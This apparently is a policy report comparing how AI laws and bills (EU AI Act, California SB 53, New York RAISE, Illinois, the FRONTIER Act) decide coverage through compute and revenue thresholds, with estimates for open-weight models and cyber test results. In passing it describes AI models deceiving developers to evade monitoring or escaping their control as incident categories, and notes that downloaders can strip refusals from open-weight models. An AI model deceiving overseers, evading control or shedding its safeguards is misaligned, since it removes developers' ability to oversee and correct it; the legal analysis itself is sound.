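# Scope limits in AI governance: what rules based on model size, developer size or federal use leave uncovered

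## What decides whether an AI rule applies to someone?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) seldom bind everyone who builds or uses it. A typical rule combines a duty, such as publishing a safety plan, reporting an accident or testing a system for bias, with a trigger that determines who owes it. Under the European Union's AI Act, using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model triggers the heaviest duties on such models. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the company must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A company whose model falls below the threshold owes none of these duties unless the Commission designates the model individually.

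The scope of an AI rule depends on its triggers, the conditions that decide whether it applies. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks for the most advanced models, up to June 2026. It found that they contain much the same duties: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. They differ in which companies, models and risks those duties cover.

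A government can also define which AI models fall within a rule's scope without imposing any duties. Executive Order 14409 of 2026 creates a category of "covered frontier models", but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the oversight as voluntary, with no licence or clearance required before release.

### Three kinds of trigger

Most of the AI rules discussed here apply based on the size of the model, the size of the company that developed it, or who uses it.

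Legislators usually measure a model's size by its training compute, the total number of operations that computers perform to train it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as an addition. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the main US state laws set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists several names for models above such thresholds: "dual-use foundation models" in US federal documents, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the EU, and "frontier models" among researchers and some legislators.

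The American compute threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025), but according to CSIS its threshold is still the reference point for most state bills.

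Triggers based on the developer use revenue, spending or the number of employees. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts the state's governor commissioned, is more wary. It points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by headcount, while a huge company in another industry that is only trying AI out would be covered. This objection is strongest against general business metrics, and a test based on AI spending would address much of it.

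The remaining kind of trigger depends on who is using the system. Such a rule can bind a federal agency that uses software to decide on benefits, but not a city or a bank that uses the same software. US federal policy reserves its strictest conditions for "high-impact AI", meaning agency uses that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Even Executive Order 14110, remembered for its compute threshold, was mostly about the government's own conduct. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the order as applying primarily to government.

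Whether a rule applies also depends on the role it addresses. A developer builds a model or a system, and a deployer uses it on or for other people. Suppose one firm trains a language model, another builds a résumé screener on top of it, and a supermarket chain runs the screener on job applicants. Both firms are developers, and the supermarket chain is a deployer. A compute trigger will normally cover only the firm that trained the model. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that the thresholds now in force all apply to training, although the developer who trains a model is generally not the deployer who runs it. Rules on federal use instead apply to the agency as deployer, and affect developers mainly through the terms on which the agency buys.

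### Why lawmakers use stand-ins for risk

Legislators care about harm, but harm is hard to measure, so each of these triggers relies on a proxy that is easier to measure. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on how such rules go wrong, borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. "Speed Limit 55" is much easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely", even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 40. Such proxies are common in law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* mentions US banks, which face heavier supervision once they hold $250 billion in assets, and online platforms, which face heavier EU duties at 45 million monthly users.

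One reason to accept training compute as a proxy is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, because it has to budget for the machines. The developer can test the model's capabilities only once the model exists, and nobody can count its users until after release. The timing limits which duties a law can impose. A law can hardly require careful handling of training data if the developer learns only after release that the law applies to it.

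Proxies also leave less to argue about. Two experts can disagree over whether a model would help someone build a weapon, but they should get roughly the same answer when they count computing operations, and the company that rented out the computers can check the count. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier AI rule in New York as evidence that letting companies alone decide whether a rule covers them may lead to "widespread null compliance". However, an outsider can verify a compute figure only with some access to the developer's machines or its cloud provider's records.

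Lawmakers also limit the scope of rules to spare small firms. Older US laws do this directly. Businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue fall below a coverage threshold in federal wage law, and employers with ten or fewer workers are exempt from some injury-recording duties. A compute threshold has a similar effect without mentioning firm size. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the cost of training the most compute-intensive models at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a threshold at that level exempts smaller developers.

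Compute is still not a good measure of danger. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, accept that tests of a model's capabilities track risk better. But they argue that such tests are harder to do and come too late to serve as the first filter, so a regulator should use compute to decide which models to look at and something more precise to decide what their developers must do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is less enthusiastic but takes a similar view, recommending that if lawmakers use compute thresholds at all, they use them as a first screen that takes little effort.

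### How to estimate training compute

A language model is, in essence, a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training runs text through the model in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of one, and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out the adjustment. That makes six, which is where the first number comes from in the formula that the European Commission (2025) gives in its guidelines on the AI Act:

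training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is a fifth above the EU threshold and about an eighth of the US threshold. For this model, the developer would owe the AI Act's heaviest duties but none of those that US state laws attach to frontier models. To reach the US threshold of 10^26 with the same number of parameters, the developer would have to train on about 167 trillion tokens.

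The term "model size" can mislead, because the formula multiplies parameters by tokens. A model with fewer parameters can therefore count as bigger under a compute threshold. In the guidelines' worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The European Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that peak they achieved. One of its examples assumes Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At that speed, the invented model would occupy 10,000 chips for about 28 days. A cloud company is likely to notice a customer of that size, which is much of the reason to think outsiders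 could verify a compute figure.

FLOP counts all the operations in a training run, while FLOP per second measures how fast a machine works. The two are easy to confuse. Even CSIS mistakenly expands the term as "floating-point operations per second" when it discusses training thresholds. Executive Order 14110 used both quantities, a total of 10^26 for models and a rate of 10^20 per second for computing clusters. A cluster running continuously at that rate would take eleven or twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

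Compute estimates are rough. The European Commission asks for accuracy within 30 percent, so the hypothetical model's true figure could be anywhere from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25, a range that includes the EU threshold. The total also depends on which operations count. Under the guidelines, developers should include those used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples they discard, but may leave out safety testing and research experiments that only inform their staff.

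Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in the main training run and ignore later fine-tuning. In 2024, fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to that total, and at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. The AI Act counts both. The choice matters only for models near a compute threshold. For example, a model with a main run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another 14 percent from fine-tuning would pass a threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if both were counted.

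### Errors, gaps and carve-outs

Lawyers call a rule underinclusive when its trigger misses something the rule should cover, and overinclusive when it catches something the rule should leave alone. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives examples of both from other technologies. In a 1967 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, which the treaty did not forbid. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars was overinclusive. It defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it.

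Moving a numerical threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another, so lawmakers need a better proxy to reduce both at once. A low compute threshold, for example, covers many harmless models, while a high one misses more of the dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler concede that nobody knows with much confidence where to set the threshold.

A threshold that works at first can become outdated as technology changes. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined by speed. The limit was 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991. As ordinary computers improved, officials raised it to 1,500 million in 1994 and, after several more increases, to 85,000 million in 2000. By then the main problem was that buyers could link many ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The rule still burdened American exporters,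 but anyone who wanted the computing power could assemble it from uncontrolled parts. The government kept the metric until 2006.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicts that AI compute thresholds will, soon after lawmakers adopt them, cover some systems they shouldn't and miss others they should. Heim and Koessler think this mismatch could grow slowly enough for regulators to keep up by adjusting the threshold. The export case partly supports both views. Officials raised the threshold six times, but raising it did not help once the speed of each machine no longer mattered.

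A coverage gap is a risk of the kind a rule exists to reduce that the rule's trigger misses. A carve-out is an exclusion that lawmakers write into a rule on purpose. Anyone can find a carve-out by reading the statute, but finding a gap takes evidence about the risk. The AI Act, for instance, exempts developers of open-source models from some of its duties if they publish the model's parameters, let others use and modify it freely, and do not make money from it. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. It is a carve-out because legislators knew about open-source models and chose to treat them more lightly. Whether it also leaves a gap depends on how dangerous the exempt models are.

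An exclusion in a law sometimes becomes a gap only later. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required royalties on digital recording equipment but excluded recordings on computer hard drives from its definitions. The Rio, an early portable MP3 player that took its music from a hard drive, came out a few years later. The record industry sued its manufacturer and lost. The court acknowledged that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but adopted it because the wording was plain.

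## Who do the current laws and bills cover?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced AI models. The EU's AI Act covers those models and many smaller ones, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would add federal rules. All five use training compute to determine who is covered. The state laws and the bill then use a developer's finances to determine who owes the heavier duties, while the EU uses compute again.

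| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who falls under it | Who owes the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations | Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Starts 1 January 2027 | As in California, if the model has a link to New York | As in California |
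| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | As in California | As in California |
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models apply since 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models, with 10^23 operations as the indicative line | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or of models the Commission designates |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill, referred to committee on 23 July 2026 | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations | Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending within 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

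### The test in the three state laws

The California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is a general model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many different tasks. The operation count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer adds later. So California, like the EU, counts the later training that Heim and Koessler would leave out. Because the threshold covers both integer and floating-point operations, a developer can't drop out of the category by switching to another number format.

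A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. The definition includes a developer that "intends to use" enough computing power, so the law can apply to a company before its model exists. But the company must use that much computing power itself. On a plain reading, a firm that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model with a small amount of compute is not a frontier developer, even though the resulting model is as capable as the original.

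A frontier developer is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, companies it controls, and companies that share an owner with it. The definition does not limit the total to revenue from AI.

These laws address catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

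The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat these definitions almost word for word. New York's legislature passed a different version in 2025, then replaced the whole text. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

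New York adds two limits. Its act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which is a weak limit for a product sold over the internet. It also exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium. SB 53 has no university exemption. These differences may not matter much in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws already amount to a national standard, because developers offer their models in all three states.

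### What every frontier developer owes under state law

A frontier developer with no revenue still has duties in all three states. When it releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of this information concerns danger, and a company could copy most of it from a product page. The duty applies only when the developer releases the model to a third party, so a developer that keeps its model for its own staff doesn't have to publish a report.

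Developers of every size must also report critical safety incidents. California gives them 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The enacted Illinois text and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) both give the 72-hour figure for Illinois, though CSIS gives 15 days.

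The definition of an incident narrows this duty considerably. The theft of a frontier model's weights (its parameters) counts in itself only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same is true of loss of control over a model. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is injured, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

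No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it did so reasonably and in good faith. California also bars every frontier developer from retaliating against employees who handle safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. Illinois protects whistleblowers too, but New York's legislature dropped protections that were in an earlier version of its act.

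In California, the Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. New York allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, also only for large developers. A smaller developer in either state could skip its transparency report or hide an incident without facing these fines. In California, an employee can still sue a smaller developer for retaliation, and the court can order the developer to stop retaliating and to pay the employee's legal fees. Illinois has the same maximum fines as New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and there too only the Attorney General can enforce them.

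This arrangement may explain why some summaries get the scope of SB 53 wrong. CSIS describes it as covering only models whose developers had at least $500 million in annual revenue. That is roughly true of the fines, but the basic transparency report, incident reporting and the ban on misleading statements apply to any "frontier developer". CSIS also gives January 2027 as the starting date. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) gives the correct date, 1 January 2026.

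### What only large developers owe

The main extra duty is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how the developer manages catastrophic risk. It must describe how the developer decides which capabilities are dangerous, how it tests for them, what it does when it finds them, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. A large developer can be fined for not doing what it promised in its framework, but the state does not set a minimum level of safety for the framework, so the developer has some reason to promise less.

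Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in their transparency reports, including the results and how far outside evaluators took part. Roughly every three months, they must send a state agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. By contrast, the public and the state may learn nothing about the dangers of a smaller frontier developer's model until an incident occurs.

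Unlike California, New York and Illinois require a large developer to file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The statement names the developer's owners and contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Only Illinois requires an annual audit by an outside party with no financial ties to the developer. The auditor checks compliance with the framework and transparency rules, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

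Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The disclosure statement and whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties for large developers start on 1 January 2028. The later date for the framework will make little difference to most of these developers, because California has required one since the start of 2026.

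### The EU's two compute lines

The EU's threshold is much lower. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is only indicative. A model above it may not be covered if it lacks generality, for instance because it does one narrow task, and a model below it may still be covered if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

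Providers of general-purpose models have a basic set of duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, these include giving information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems and having a policy for complying with European copyright law. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider has the heavier duties as well. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk in the American laws because it includes risks to fundamental rights.

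Neither EU test depends on revenue, so a start-up and a trillion-dollar company that place identical models on the EU market have the same kinds of duties.

The EU also has an explicit rule for companies that modify someone else's model, a case that the American definitions mostly leave out. Slaughter and May explain that the modifier generally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute. For an original model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is about 6.7 × 10^25. Often, though, the modifier cannot find out the original figure. In that case, if the original poses systemic risk, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is twenty times lower in this example. Few companies use even that much compute to adapt a model.

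### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The House referred it the same day to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action on the bill as of 9 September 2026. If the Act passed, it would stop states from imposing new duties on the subjects it covers.

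The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' compute threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts developers into three tiers. The lowest includes every frontier developer. To count as large, a developer and its affiliates must have had both more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the previous 36 months. To count as very large, they must have had both more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. The calculation is repeated on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company could move up a tier mid-year.

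The spending figure covers money for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for it. The bill's revenue test for large developers is much easier to meet than the states' test. Its $50 million over three years averages about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of the $500 million that California requires. The spending test therefore does more than the revenue test to limit which developers the bill covers.

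Each tier adds duties to those below it:

- **Every frontier developer** must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, avoid knowingly inaccurate statements in that report, and report critical safety incidents to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours.
- **Large frontier developers** must also publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, pay for a yearly compliance audit, register with the department, and report regularly on catastrophic risk from internal use.
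- **Very large frontier developers** must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which reports at least every six months.

The auditor checks whether the developer has kept to its own framework, while the verification organisation judges whether that framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. None of the three state laws provides for a licensed outsider to make that kind of judgement.

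For small frontier developers, the bill is stricter than state law in two ways. They would have to report theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model even if nobody were hurt. Frontier developers of every size would also face fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* also describes a power to suspend or restrict a model from a frontier developer of any size if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

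The transparency report has to include every assessment of catastrophic risk that the developer conducted under its framework. Only large developers need a framework, so a small developer without one would seem to have nothing to include under this requirement.

Under the bill, the Department of Commerce would have to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but could not lower them. This seems inconsistent with the bill's instruction to set each threshold where it best captures the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If cheaper models turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to lower the thresholds itself.

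### Three invented developers

Three hypothetical companies illustrate how the tests can give different results for the same company. Developer A has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and had $800 million in revenue last year. Developer B has trained an identical model, but had $20 million in revenue last year and has spent $2 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. Developer C has trained a model with 3 × 10^24 operations and released it as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters.

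| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer, basic duties only | Outside |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model with systemic risk | General-purpose model with systemic risk | General-purpose model, perhaps with the open-source exemption |
| FRONTIER Act | Large if it spent at least $1 billion on AI in 36 months, otherwise lowest tier | Large if its revenue over 36 months exceeded $50 million, otherwise lowest tier | Outside |

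State law clearly covers A. Its compute is twice the threshold and its revenue is $300 million above the minimum, so it must meet every requirement in all three states. Under the federal bill, its tier depends on its AI development spending over three years, which the states don't ask for. If A spent $400 million a year, its total would be $1.2 billion and it would count as large. At $300 million a year, its total would be $900 million and it would stay in the lowest tier, which requires no framework or audit. With steady sales, A could not reach the very large tier, because three years at $800 million come to $2.4 billion, less than half of what that tier requires.

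B's model is as capable as A's, yet in California B would not have to publish a framework or summarise any risk assessment, and the state could not fine it for failing to report an incident. B's $2 billion in spending does not count towards the state test. If a company with $600 million in annual revenue bought control of B, B would become a large developer without any change to its model.

The federal bill would take B's spending into account, but B would count as large only if it also earned more than $50 million over the past 36 months. If B earned $20 million in each of the past three years, its total would be $60 million and it would count as large. If it sold nothing until last year and then earned $20 million, it would owe only the basic duties. The model and the spending are the same in both cases, so it is hard to see why B's early sales should decide whether anyone audits its safety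 precautions.

B, with $20 million in revenue, would have owed none of the frontier duties under the discussion draft that came before the bill, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the draft counted a company as a frontier developer, even in the lowest tier, only if it had more than $50 million in revenue. The bill's sponsors moved the revenue test up a tier, so B would now at least have to report incidents.

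The EU treats A and B alike. Their models are at twenty times the 10^25 threshold, so both companies must meet the full set of duties if they offer those models in the EU.

C's training compute is 3 percent of the American threshold, so this model would not subject C to any duty in the three state laws or the federal bill, whatever C's revenue. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold, but do not require it. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature accepted that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that new legislation might then be needed.

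In the EU, C's model is at thirty times the lower line and a little under a third of the upper one, so C is a provider of a general-purpose model without presumed systemic risk. The exemption for open-source models depends on C's licence and on whether C makes money from the model, as well as on open weights. If C qualifies, it does not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on its model. It would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

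C falls outside the American laws because of its model, and a much bigger company would be treated the same way for the same model. If A released a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations alongside its large one, its published framework would only need to cover the large one, and A would owe no transparency report on the small one in any of the three states.

### How many models are above each line

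The best public counts come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of notable models. Using Epoch's May 2026 data, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. By these counts, the EU would presume that about eighteen models pose systemic risk, while only three would meet the American definition of a frontier model.

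The EU's lower threshold covers many more models. When the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. That count is now well over a year old and surely too low.

The figure of three also undercounts the models that the American laws cover. It leaves out models released after May 2026 and, more importantly, any model whose training compute outsiders know too little to estimate. All three models belong to xAI and OpenAI. Anthropic's Mythos is not among them, although CSIS itself describes how the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities led the White House to consider reviewing models before release. Anthropic may have trained Mythos with less than 10^26 operations, but it seems more likely that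 nobody outside the company knows enough to make an estimate.

SB 53 applies to a model based on the compute that actually went into it, whether or not anyone outside the company can work out the figure. CSIS's conclusion that the law would in practice cover only the three models on the list and their two developers therefore does not follow. Public information supports saying only that at least three models were above 10^26 in May 2026, and that the number in December is almost certainly higher.

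Outsiders can easily misjudge whether a company's training run crosses the threshold. Suppose a company is known to have used 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a training run but has not revealed how long the run lasted or how efficiently the chips worked. If the run took 20 to 40 days at 30 to 50 percent of peak speed, it used between about 5 × 10^25 and 1.7 × 10^26 operations. The company could therefore be well over the threshold, or below it and not a frontier developer.

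The state laws do little to settle such cases, because they do not require transparency reports to disclose training compute. New York will help somewhat from 2027, when its new AI office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar federal list. Both lists would name companies, not models, and New York's would omit a developer like B, which has a frontier model but little revenue.

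## Can a dangerous model fall below a compute threshold?

A model can fall far below the American threshold of 10^26 operations and still have some of the abilities that frontier laws are meant to address. The model trained by Developer C, the invented company, with 3 × 10^24 operations has real counterparts, such as DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in December 2024.

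DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that only some of its parameters work on any given token. The compute formula uses these "active" parameters instead of the full count, because the computer skips the others. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The result is about a third of the EU threshold and 3 percent of the American one.

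Chinese developers have published enough data to do the same calculation for several open-weight models from 2026. The figures for DeepSeek's newer models come from its technical reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). For Z.ai's GLM-5, the technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), gives the number of tokens, and a news article, *GLM-5 Scales Up*, gives the number of active parameters.

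| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 43% |

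These estimates are probably low because they cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the post-training that turns it into a useful assistant. The formula also ignores attention, the work of relating each token to earlier ones. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, explain that attention adds little when the training texts are short, as most usually are. These omissions could matter for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which would cross the EU threshold with about 3 percent more compute. GLM-5 would need another 46 percent.

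Using total instead of active parameters would cause a much larger error. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters in total, and putting that number into the formula would give 1.3 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold. The estimate from active parameters is about 7 percent of that threshold.

### How well do these models perform on hacking tests?

The best evidence on dangerous abilities below the threshold concerns cyberattacks. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a later model in its series, in June 2026, and two government institutes tested it. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber ability as equal to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

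Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result with its own tests. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier.

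Longer attacks were harder for the open models. AISI also tested them on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 and then stalled, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model than Opus 4.5. AISI considers this comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders, so a real attack on a well-protected company would be harder.

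The amount of compute used to train the closed models is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Opus 4, a predecessor of Opus 4.6, took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but called the figure speculative and gave a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Even the low end of that range is seven times GLM-5's pre-training compute. If Opus 4.6 took at least as much compute as Opus 4, GLM-5.2 matched a model well above the EU threshold and perhaps above the American one.

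The comparison with older models is easier. Epoch AI estimated that training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3. A model that matches the best of February 2026 should be well ahead of all three at hacking. Epoch AI also estimated 1.2 × 10^25 for Z.ai's own GLM-4, from early 2024, which is nearly twice the pre-training compute of GLM-5. The EU's presumption of systemic risk would therefore be more likely to cover the older, much weaker model than the new one.

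None of this proves that GLM-5.2 poses a catastrophic risk as the state laws define it. It was well behind the strongest American models. On a test of building attacks from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, CAISI scored it at 21, compared with 38 for Opus 4.8 and 57 for Mythos Preview. But GLM-5.2 never refused any of the ten such tasks CAISI used to test its safeguards, and people who download an open-weight model can remove whatever refusals it has.

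### Why compute was once a better guide

Training compute became a legal trigger because it predicted fairly well what a language model could do. Researchers measure how badly a model predicts text by its "loss", and they found that loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give a widely used formula:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large the model gets, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow, and increasing either one takes more compute. A model with a lower loss usually does better on practical tasks, although ability on a given task can stay flat as the loss falls and then rise abruptly.

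Epoch AI used this relationship in reverse, estimating a model's compute from its test scores when the developer had not disclosed it. On models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, accurate enough to tell a model trained with 10^24 operations from one trained with 10^26. But Epoch AI calibrated the method only on models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, and did not use it for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The relationship was good among models of the same period that were built in much the same way.

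The formula's constants, A, B, α and β, depend on how developers build and train a model. As these methods improve, developers can reach the same loss with less compute.

### Better algorithms

Estimates of this improvement vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares pairs of models directly and finds a median factor of about 10, but its individual results range from 2 to 400 and it describes the method as "quite unreliable". *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates between 3 and 60.

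How long a fixed threshold covers a given capability depends heavily on how fast the compute requirement falls. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 operations this year. If the requirement halves every year, a developer could reach that capability with 10^25 operations in a little over three years. If it falls tenfold every year, that would take one year, and if it falls sixtyfold, about seven months.

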